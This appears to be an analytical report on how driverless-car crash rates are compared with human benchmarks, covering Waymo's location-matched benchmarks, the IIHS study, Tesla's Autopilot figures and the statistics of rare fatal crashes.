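A county average treats every mile in the county alike, but a taxi fleet drives mostly where people want taxis. Chen and colleagues at Waymo addressed this in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024). Their method divides a county into small areas, calculates the human crash rate in each and weights it by the fleet's share of miles there:

B = Σ (mᵢ ÷ M) × (cᵢ ÷ vᵢ)

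Here mᵢ is the fleet's mileage in area i, M is its total mileage, cᵢ is the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes in that area, and vᵢ is the human mileage there. The formula standardises the human rate to the fleet's mix of places.

Suppose human drivers cover 100 million miles a year in a county's downtown, with 40 vehicles in serious crashes, and 400 million miles in the rest of the county, with 60. Their rates are 0.40 per million miles downtown and 0.15 elsewhere, and the county average is 0.20. If a fleet drives half of its miles downtown, its matched benchmark is

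0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.275

If this fleet's rate were 0.24, it would be 20% above the county average but 13% below the rate for human drivers on the streets the fleet uses. If the fleet had stayed out of downtown, the human benchmark would be 0.15, and a rate of 0.24 would be 60% above it.

The adjustment has mostly raised the human benchmark, because ride-hailing demand is concentrated in dense districts. Chen and colleagues used over 20 million driverless Waymo miles and found that, depending on crash severity, reweighting raised the benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County. In Los Angeles County, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase.

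The method works less well for rare outcomes. On San Francisco's surface streets in 2022, 271 passenger vehicles were in crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, and only 34 were in fatal ones. Spread over a hundred areas, that averages fewer than three of the 271 vehicles per area and about one of the 34 for every three areas. The fatality benchmark for a fleet that does much of its driving in a few areas would therefore depend on a handful of crashes. Pooling several years of human data would help, but would include years in which the fleet drove little or not at all.

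Outsiders can repeat the calculation using a file of the miles and benchmark crashes used in the adjustment, which Waymo (2025) lists in the release notes to its Safety Impact Data Hub.

### Benchmarks by city

In the hub's newest release, with data to June 2026, the human rate of serious injury or worse is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. The rates were 0.12 and 0.44 in the previous release, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 June and which had data to March. The table compares the last three releases with the county rates that Scanlon and colleagues calculated before any reweighting.

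| Serious injury or worse, vehicles per million miles | County, 2022 | Data to December 2025 | Data to March 2026 | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Austin | – | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | – | – | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| All locations | – | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

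Human drivers in San Francisco have about four times the rate of those in Phoenix. San Francisco's benchmark fell by about 11% between the last two releases, and human driving is unlikely to have changed that much in three months. The benchmark can also fall because the fleet has started driving in safer places or because newer human data have replaced older data. A shift to safer places is plausible here because Waymo counts its mileage for the whole San Francisco Bay Area, which includes quieter suburbs. Anyone comparing two releases has to check whether the human benchmark has changed.

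The benchmark for all locations is an average of the city benchmarks, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city. It works out to about 57 expected serious crashes over 271 million miles, or 0.21 per million. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 56% of the expected crashes, so the overall comparison depends heavily on its benchmark. If the Bay Area's rate were 0.31 per million, as in the unweighted 2022 figure for San Francisco County, the expected total would drop from 57 to about 50.

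### What remains unmatched

Waymo (2023) said that a fair comparison between automated systems should account for road type, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. Its human benchmarks now match road type directly and density indirectly, through location, but do not match weather or hours.

Matching hours is difficult because, as Waymo explains, the public data give human miles in each area only as an annual average. Waymo knows when its own cars drive. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low for a fleet that does more night driving than the public and too high for one that does less. Chen and colleagues found enough data to match the time of day in San Francisco, which changed the human crash rate by between −2% and +16%, depending on severity. This is smaller than the largest effect of location, but it describes one city and one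 service, and a fleet that stopped driving at dusk would need a much larger adjustment.

To account for weather, Waymo relies on comparing its cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo says none of those cities had appreciable snowfall, so neither group drove much in snow. However, matching by city does not correct for hours when a storm closes the service, because human crashes during those hours stay in the benchmark while the fleet drives no miles. The error is probably small where storms are rare, since rain, snow and sleet together account for only about 9% of US road deaths.

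Choices within the operational design domain are harder to detect. The formula assumes that within each small area the fleet spreads its miles over the streets as human drivers do, but a routing program could favor quiet streets. If people in an area drive half of their miles on large arterials and half on local streets, at the national urban rates of 1.85 and 0.76 deaths per 100 million miles, their average rate is 1.31. A fleet that drives only a quarter of its miles on the arterials should be compared with a benchmark of 1.03, so the area average would overstate the human rate by 26%. Pick-up points raise the same problem, because an operator can ask passengers to walk round the corner so that the car need not stop on a busy road or turn left across traffic.

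Speed is different, because choosing a speed within the limit is part of driving. Comparing a fleet that obeys the limit only with human drivers who also obey it would remove one of the ways the fleet may be safer. Routes are less clear. SAE's definition of the driving task excludes the choice of where to travel, which suggests matching on routes when measuring how well the system drives. But an analyst measuring whether passengers reach their destinations more safely should credit the operator for choosing a safer route, preferably by comparing deaths per trip rather than deaths per mile.

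Some researchers work around the missing mileage data by comparing the features of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. It also describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Such methods can show that a fleet has an unusual share of one type of crash, but not whether it crashes more often per mile.

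None of these gaps seems large enough to explain Waymo's injury results. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, and lowering that benchmark by a quarter would still leave a reduction of about 93%. But if a fleet were reported to be only 15% safer than human drivers, one unmatched condition could account for the whole difference.

### Which human drivers to use

All these benchmarks describe the average local driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Researchers have proposed comparing autonomous vehicles with other groups of drivers, and each comparison measures something different.

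| Human drivers | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone driving locally | How would crashes change if the fleet replaced a typical local mile? | The average includes drunk and reckless driving |
| Ride-hail drivers | How would crashes change if it replaced human ride-hailing? | Companies report crashes inconsistently |
| Sober, attentive drivers | Does the system drive as well as a careful person? | Nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive |
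| Drivers of recent cars | How much of the benefit comes from the driving rather than from a newer car? | The published rates are for insurance claims |

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver because it wants to measure the change from the status quo. This is reasonable for estimating the effect on public health, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a sober friend needs a stricter benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers.

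Ride-hail drivers' work is the closest match, since they too drive through busy districts and stop at the kerb. In 2023 Flannagan and colleagues studied 5.6 million miles of human driving in San Francisco, mostly by ride-hail drivers, and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles. Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, compared its first million driverless miles with this rate. The estimate is 3.7 to 6.2 times the San Francisco rates that Scanlon and colleagues calculated for any damage or injury. Scanlon and colleagues could not tell whether their own correction was too small or the ride-hail study had counted lighter contacts.

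Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), criticised the ride-hail estimate more directly. They object that the study had a high-confidence rate for a small part of the city but used a different, higher one for the whole of San Francisco. A higher human rate makes any fleet look better. Chen and Shladover built their own benchmark from crashes that ride-hail companies reported to California's regulator, but those reports follow no common standard and do not record whether anyone was hurt.

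The transport researcher Noah Goodall has estimated that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at about two-thirds of the average rate. Applying that ratio to San Francisco's rate of 0.39 serious crashes per million miles would give a benchmark of 0.26. The true figure may be lower, because Goodall's ratio covers crashes in general and alcohol plays a larger part in severe ones. Waymo also compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but in studies of how to avoid particular collisions, which don't require mileage data.

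Limiting the benchmark to newer cars makes a smaller difference. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which its fleet had 88% fewer property-damage claims than the average driver and 86% fewer than drivers of recent models. For injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%. These figures imply that drivers of recent models made about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall.

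### Tesla's Autopilot figures

Tesla's quarterly safety reports on Autopilot show how much crash rates can differ when driving conditions aren't matched. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so Tesla's figures measure it together with the human driver who supervises it. For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use and one for every 1.29 million miles in Teslas without it. It compared both with a US average of roughly one crash per 700,000 miles.

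People use Autopilot mainly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. One study of instrumented cars found that the crash rate on interstates was 20% of the rate in urban driving. Suppose that cars have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 5 elsewhere, and that 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles are on freeways. Autopilot miles would then have 1.4 crashes per million and other miles 3.8. Autopilot would appear 63% safer even if it made no difference on any road.

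Goodall tested Tesla's earlier figures in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data* (2024). Teslas using Autopilot had a crash rate 43% lower than Teslas using only active safety features such as automatic braking. After he adjusted for differences in freeway driving, the gap shrank to 10%. He also calculated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. He could not compare Teslas directly with the general public because Tesla had not clearly defined how severe a crash had to be to count.

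The remaining 10% may not be an effect of Autopilot either. Drivers choose when to switch it on and may take over when traffic or weather becomes difficult. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds before the impact. This includes crashes after a last-moment takeover, but not those that happen when a driver has chosen to drive manually through a storm.

In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate highway and non-highway figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable driver-assistance feature. This removes the largest known distortion, but the figures do not account for location, time of day or driver age, and drivers still choose which miles to drive with the system on.

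### Whether matching favours the fleet

Nearly every adjustment in Waymo's benchmark has raised the human crash rate, and Waymo's employees designed the adjustments, which could be grounds for scepticism. Together, the adjustments nearly double the number of serious crashes expected of human drivers over Waymo's 271 million miles, from about 30 at the 2022 national rate for passenger vehicles on surface streets (0.11 per million miles) to 57 under the matched benchmark.

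The adjustments raise the rate because of where Waymo drives. The same formula would lower the benchmark for a fleet in quiet suburbs, and it lowered one for Los Angeles. Using national rates would also have made Waymo look better in Phoenix, where the matched benchmark is slightly below 0.11. The sceptic has a stronger case about the conditions that nobody has matched, because a company has more reason to look for missing adjustments that would help it than for ones that would hurt it.

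Developers can object that matching gives them no credit for caution. If a company keeps its cars off the road in fog, a matched benchmark also excludes the miles that human drivers travel in fog. That exclusion is appropriate when the question is how well the system drives. Whether keeping the cars off the road prevents any deaths depends on what the would-be passengers do in the fog, which a rate per mile cannot measure.

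### What the RAVE checklist requires

In 2024 a group of researchers from universities, insurers and ADS companies, including Waymo and Cruise, agreed on fifteen recommendations for such studies. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) divides them into specific items and labels most as "required" or "recommended". Researchers should follow the required items where they apply and the data allow, and could follow the recommended ones.

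Researchers are required to address differences in how crashes are reported, match the units and state where the fleet drove. Addressing differences in exposure, such as road type, weather or time of day, is only recommended, presumably because requiring it would disqualify almost every study. Of the 20 benchmarks that *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* compares, only the one by Chen and colleagues accounts for the time of day.

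Other checklist items partly make up for this. Researchers must discuss the biases that their data and choices may cause, and where a bias remains, they should prefer the assumption that makes the ADS look less safe. The checklist also recommends a table comparing the fleet's driving with the human driving, which would show if only one group drove at night. Researchers can therefore follow every required item and still compare a daytime fleet with human drivers at all hours, provided that they disclose the mismatch and draw only conclusions that the data support.

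## What driverless fleets' crash records show

Most of what outsiders know about how often driverless cars crash comes from two analyses of Waymo's fleet, one by an insurance research institute and one by Waymo. They use different human benchmarks, but both rely on crash reports Waymo filed with NHTSA and mileage Waymo published.

### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time, and people drove 222 billion. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways then, so the human data exclude freeways too.

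Waymo's researchers adjust for unreported crashes by raising their estimate of the injury rate for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues instead shortened the list of automated driving system (ADS) crashes, which included many minor contacts. They read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers usually judged that nobody would have called the police.

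The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents on private property, incidents in which a human was driving and incidents that were not really crashes, which left 736 with a usable account. They judged 80 of these reportable and another 79 "maybe" reportable, and counted both groups, which makes the automated driving systems look worse. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of the 159.

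The driverless vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers read the crash accounts. Before they excluded any crashes on that basis, driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. If only the 25 clear cases count, Waymo's rate is 0.5 per million miles, or 88% below the human rate. For Waymo's rate to equal the human rate, the researchers must have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

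An error that large is unlikely. Across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers dismissed, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the clear ones. If those shares also hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes. A rate based on those 83 would still be 59% below the human rate. The test also biases the comparison against the ADS in one respect, because real people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

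### Results by city

| Urban area, 2021–2024 | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

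Waymo had two crashes in Austin, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. One fewer crash would have halved Waymo's rate, so the Austin figure is not evidence that Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers.

The difference may be smaller in San Francisco because Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco County, while the human benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Scanlon and colleagues calculated a rate of 5.86 for passenger vehicles on the county's surface streets in 2022, and Waymo's 1.56 is 73% below that. The two human rates also differ in how the researchers handled California's records, so geography may not explain the whole gap between them. Still, the restricted area probably made Waymo look worse in this comparison, because the streets it served had more crashes per mile than the surrounding region.

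The four-city total also weights the cities differently for Waymo and human drivers. San Francisco accounted for 32% of Waymo's miles but only 12% of human miles. If human drivers had divided their miles among the four cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84, and Waymo's would have been 67% lower instead of 68%.

### Speed limits and darkness

Teoh and colleagues could not match the two groups' driving by speed limit, hour or district within each urban area. They could only compare the conditions in which crashes happened.

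| Share of crashes | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 48% | 8% |
| Speed limit above 45 mph | 0% | 20% |
| In the dark | 41% | 27% |
| On a wet road | 3% | 5% |

These shares don't measure risk, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many miles its cars drove in each condition. Of its 64 crashes, 31 were on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. If Waymo drove 80% of its miles on those streets, its crash rate was 0.8 per million miles there and 3.3 elsewhere. If it drove 30% of its miles on them, the rates were 2.1 there and 0.9 elsewhere.

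The difference in speed limits could bias the comparison in Waymo's favour. If people crash less per mile on slow streets, the human crash rate for all surface streets is too high a benchmark for a fleet that spends much of its time on slow ones. Deaths are probably rarer per mile on slow streets, but it is less clear that police-reported crashes overall are, because busy downtown streets often have low limits and many minor collisions. Some of the difference in speed limits also comes from San Francisco, where Waymo had 39% of its crashes and human drivers had 7% of theirs. Cruise had 78% of its driverless crashes in San Francisco and 88% on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less.

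Faster roads can explain only part of why Waymo's crash rate is lower. Police recorded no speed limit for 24% of the human drivers' crashes. Of the rest, 26% were on roads with a limit above 45 mph and 10% on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less. Excluding the roads above 45 mph would lower the human rate by at most 26%, to 3.0, and Waymo's rate would still be 58% lower than that.

The data don't set such a limit on the effect of slow streets, but an example shows how large it might be. Suppose people drive 20% of their surface-street miles where the speed limit is 25 mph or less. With 10% of their crashes there, their crash rate on those streets would be half the average, or 2.03. Waymo's rate would be 37% lower than that even if it had driven only on those slow streets. Half of its crashes were on faster streets, so it also drove elsewhere.

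Darkness probably biases the comparison the other way, since people crash more per mile late at night and Waymo may do more of its driving then. The 41% could also mean that the ADS drives worse in the dark than in daylight. If Waymo drove the same share of its miles in the dark as people do, its crash rate would be 52% below theirs in the dark and 74% below in the light. Its advantage in the dark would vanish only if its share of miles driven in the dark were less than half of people's, which is unlikely for a taxi service that Waymo advertises as running at all hours.

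### Waymo's own results

Waymo's September 2026 release covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, more than five times as many as the IIHS study. Waymo did the analysis itself and matched its human benchmark by location.

| Vehicles in crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
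| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's percentages imply only three crashes with a serious injury or worse, two in the San Francisco Bay Area and one in Phoenix. If such crashes occur at random, a count of three is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The result for any injury is based on far more crashes, but it depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco therefore accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. Without that city, the reduction is 73%.

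The benchmark also includes the correction for injury crashes that people do not report. Without it, the reduction across all cities would be about 74%. The correction has an even larger effect on the number of crashes avoided. Waymo's announcement claims that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, based on 841 fewer injury crashes. If the benchmark counted only police-reported human crashes, the number would be about 510. Some correction is reasonable, but it accounts for more than a third of the 841.

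Waymo compares its cars only with human driving on surface streets, saying it does not yet have enough freeway miles for a separate result. It does not say whether its total of 271.3 million miles excludes freeway driving. Including freeway miles would overstate the fleet's advantage, because people crash less often on freeways, but the effect would be small if there are few such miles. If 10% of the total were freeway miles, and people crashed a fifth as often there, the benchmark should be 8% lower, and the reduction in injury crashes would be about 81% instead of 82%.

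The results have changed little since the previous release, which Waymo announced in June 2026. That release covered about 220 million miles and reported reductions of 94% for serious injuries and 82% for both airbag deployments and injuries of any kind. By then Waymo had begun serving airports and had connected the parts of its service area around San Francisco, so the results are some evidence that the advantage is not confined to a few easy districts. However, the figures are cumulative. About four-fifths of the miles in the new release were already in the old one, and a recent decline in safety in one district would barely change the totals.

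### Differences in crash types

Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares types of crashes, which requires no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. It compares 828 ADS crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles. Of the ADS crashes, 456 were driverless, or 576 if cars with a remote operator are counted. A large language model sorted the companies' written accounts by crash type.

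Jang tried five rules for removing very minor crashes. The strictest required an injury or an airbag deployment, and the loosest included every crash that a reasonable person might have reported. Jang also reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which the ADS fleets drive. Under every rule, with or without the reweighting, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. When cars with remote operators are included, the single-vehicle share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, and the turning share was 0.23 to 0.46 times.

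The finding on single-vehicle crashes is firmer than the one on turns across another vehicle's path. Jang checked the language model against the coded fields in the reports and found that it had put too many ADS crashes in the single-vehicle category, so correcting its errors makes the difference larger. The coded fields cannot identify turns across another vehicle's path, but they do record left turns and U-turns. Jang counted every crash between motor vehicles that involved a left turn or U-turn, which should set an upper limit. Even by that count, driverless cars had a smaller share of these crashes than human drivers before the human crashes were reweighted to match the ADS's conditions. After reweighting, the driverless share was 1.24 or 1.35 times as large as the human share, so the finding on turns then depends on the language model's classifications.

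Other differences depended on which vehicle's tow counted. When crashes were included if either vehicle was towed, backing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. But companies tow their own cars for reasons that have little to do with damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained, and the share of sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times.

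Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall, according to IIHS. A small share of single-vehicle crashes would not by itself show that a fleet has fewer of them per mile, because the share also shrinks when other drivers often hit the fleet's vehicles from behind. Waymo's own analysis also found the largest reductions in single-vehicle and intersection crashes, with 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes and 96% fewer intersection injury crashes.

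### How much the restriction could explain

Rear-end crashes offer a rough check on how easy a fleet's streets are. A driver has limited control over being hit from behind, so researchers use how often it happens to measure exposure to other traffic. If Waymo's advantage came mostly from quiet streets, other drivers should rear-end its cars much less often than they rear-end one another.

Waymo's cars were in 34 rear-end crashes in which an airbag deployed, while Waymo expected human drivers to be in 57. Each two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers would have been struck in about half of those 57 crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's car was struck in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. If the same proportion holds here, other drivers hit Waymo's cars about 29 times. That is very close to the 28 or 29 expected for human drivers, so the traffic around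 the fleet does not seem much safer than the traffic in the human benchmark.

This check could miss a bias if the ADS brakes more sharply than people do. It would then be struck more often than its surroundings alone would cause, which could mask the effect of driving on easier streets. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were not stationary more often than human-driven ones. But that comparison does not test how hard the cars had braked beforehand.

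The IIHS data are consistent with a larger effect. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones. The estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. If easier streets accounted for the whole 40% and reduced all types of crash equally, the human rate on Waymo's streets would be 2.4 instead of 4.06. Waymo's rate would then be 47% lower than the human one, and the restriction would explain more than half of the measured gap.

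An effect of that size is possible for the IIHS study, which matched only by urban area and by leaving out freeways. It is less likely for Waymo's results, which also match location within each city. If the true human rate were 40% below Waymo's benchmark, Waymo's cars would still have 70% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The choice of streets could explain all of the fleet's advantage in the IIHS study only if people crashed less than a third as often on those streets as on surface streets across the same urban areas. Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries would have to be about 19 times too high to explain all of its advantage.

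On this evidence, the restriction probably explains some of the measured advantage in crashes but not most of it. In rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars are struck about as often as expected but seldom strike anyone else, and the choice of streets cannot easily account for that difference. Jang found the same pattern across companies. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle only about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Leaving out Waymo gives a similar ratio of 0.14, though on so few crashes that it could be as high as 0.45.

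### Fleets without published mileage

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release on the study, so the same calculation can't be made for other fleets. The researchers judged 50 Cruise crashes, 10 Zoox crashes and 10 crashes from all other companies combined to be possibly reportable, but could not calculate a usable rate from any of these counts.

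Zoox's ten crashes would match the human rate of 4.06 per million miles if its cars had driven about 2.5 million miles. Its rate would be about half the human rate over 5 million miles and about double over 1.2 million. Cruise had 41 of its 50 crashes in driverless operation, which it ended in October 2023. The researchers judged 35% of Cruise's crashes possibly reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's typical reported crash may therefore have been more serious than Waymo's, but these percentages don't measure how often its cars crashed.

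Companies redact parts of nearly all the accounts in their crash reports, and sometimes an entire account. They also record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that an analyst who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and could easily mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's.

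Since a rule change in June 2025, companies no longer have to report every crash with less than $1,000 of damage. They must still report one if their car struck another vehicle or object, or if no other vehicle was involved. No human crash data follow such a rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its minor crashes with human ones. The change does not affect Waymo's figures for injuries and airbag deployments.

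Waymo's published record also lags behind its expansion. It opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026, after carrying riders from a waiting list there since February, but its September results cover only Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo waits until a city has enough miles for a statistical comparison before including it. This avoids results as uncertain as IIHS's for Austin, but leaves the places where the system has driven least out of the headline figures.

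Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised miles. Outsiders could then calculate a crash rate for each fleet. To check whether a fleet drives in easier conditions, they would also need its mileage by speed limit and time of day, which the proposal does not include.

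## Why deaths are harder to compare than crashes

Waymo's cars have been in enough crashes for a statistical comparison with human drivers, but in very few fatal ones. In a worked example covering 71.1 million driverless miles, Waymo counts 34 crashes that deployed an airbag, compared with about 117 expected for human drivers. Human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over the same distance, so even zero fatal crashes would be little evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower fatality rate.

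### How many miles a fleet needs

Statisticians usually model rare crashes with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If a fleet has λ fatal crashes per mile on average and drives M miles, the probability of exactly k fatal crashes is

P(k) = e^(−λM) × (λM)^k ÷ k!

For no fatal crashes, this is simply e^(−λM). Suppose a fleet has had none, and its developer wants to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below a benchmark B. A fleet whose true rate was B must then have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

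e^(−BM) ≤ 0.05, so M ≥ ln(20) ÷ B ≈ 3 ÷ B

To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death. If the benchmark were 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, it would need about 600 million. Waymo's published intervals are two-sided, a stricter test that would require 23% more miles.

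The number of miles rises with every fatal crash the fleet has.

| Fatal crashes so far | Crashes expected at the benchmark | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million | At 1.10 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 136 million | 272 million | 599 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 216 million | 431 million | 949 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 286 million | 572 million | 1.26 billion |
| 3 | 7.8 | 352 million | 705 million | 1.55 billion |

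Calculations of this kind go back to a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites that paper, among other sources, for an estimate that statistically significant conclusions about deaths would require more than 10 billion miles. That is far more than 272 million because a fleet that is only somewhat safer than people will still have fatal crashes. With a benchmark of 1.10, a fleet whose true rate is half the benchmark needs about 1.7 billion miles for an 80% chance of passing the test, and a fleet that is 20% safer than the benchmark needs about 13 billion.

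An easier operational design domain makes the test harder to pass because the matched benchmark is lower, but a developer who uses the national average avoids this difficulty. Suppose a fleet drives exactly as well as people do in conditions where their fatality rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles. After 272 million miles, it has about a one in four chance of having had no fatal crash, in which case its developer could correctly claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1.10. That would also be true of any average driver who kept to the same conditions.

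The Poisson model also assumes a constant rate, but a fleet's software and territory keep changing. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for a comparison. Pooling is common in vehicle safety research, but it means a fleet can pass the test mostly because of miles driven by older software in its first few cities.

### Expected deaths in the IIHS study

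In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 fatal-crash involvements for human drivers in about 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is not comparable with the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which also includes freeways.

At the human rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million driverless miles, but they were involved in none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have the same record with probability e^(−1.1), or about one third, so the record is very weak evidence of a lower death rate.

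The true probability may be even higher, because the benchmark does not match Waymo's driving conditions. Waymo probably drove a much larger share of its miles on slow streets than people do. If the human rate on Waymo's mix of streets were half the average, a fleet of human drivers would have had a 58% chance of no fatal crash. The human figures also include motorcycles and heavy trucks. But Waymo may have driven more at night, when people have more fatal crashes per mile.

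### Fatal crashes involving driverless cars

The reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 include no fatal crash involving a Level 4 vehicle. Teoh and colleagues assumed that none had gone unreported, since a death would have attracted wide press coverage.

Before that, in March 2018, an automated test car that Uber was developing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. It had a safety driver aboard, so it does not count as driverless.

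At least two fatal crashes have since involved driverless Waymo cars:

- **San Francisco, 19 January 2025.** A Waymo had stopped at a red light when another car hit it from behind at high speed, according to a second-hand summary on SegmentFault, a site for software developers. Six cars were involved in the pile-up, which killed one person and injured five. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* calls it the first fatal crash of a Level 4 vehicle operating with no human aboard.
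- **Tempe, 14 September 2025.** At about 1:30 a.m., an empty Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later another car struck the rider and drove off. This is the account of a Waymo spokesperson, which Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) takes from local news. Waymo's report to NHTSA also describes the second impact and confirms that the ADS was driving.

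Lists of autonomous vehicle incidents kept by outsiders differ in what they count. Particle News' *Motorcyclist dies after Tempe crash involving Waymo robotaxi and hit-and-run* counts the Tempe crash as the third fatal US crash involving an autonomous vehicle, probably because it includes Uber's. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* covers cases the agency has chosen to examine, such as a Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, rather than keeping a record of deaths.

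Waymo's cars may have been in other fatal crashes, but the company's own figures limit how many. Up to June 2026, Waymo counts only three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, two in the San Francisco Bay Area and one in Phoenix. The Phoenix crash is presumably the one in Tempe, which is part of the same urban area, and one of the Bay Area crashes is presumably the pile-up. That leaves at most one other fatal crash in the five cities Waymo reports on, unless Waymo is still missing a police report or the crash was one in which nothing touched the Waymo, which the count omits.

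### What two or three fatal crashes can show

The table's figure of 272 million miles for a benchmark of 1.10 applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. Its closeness to Waymo's total of 271 million driverless miles is a coincidence.

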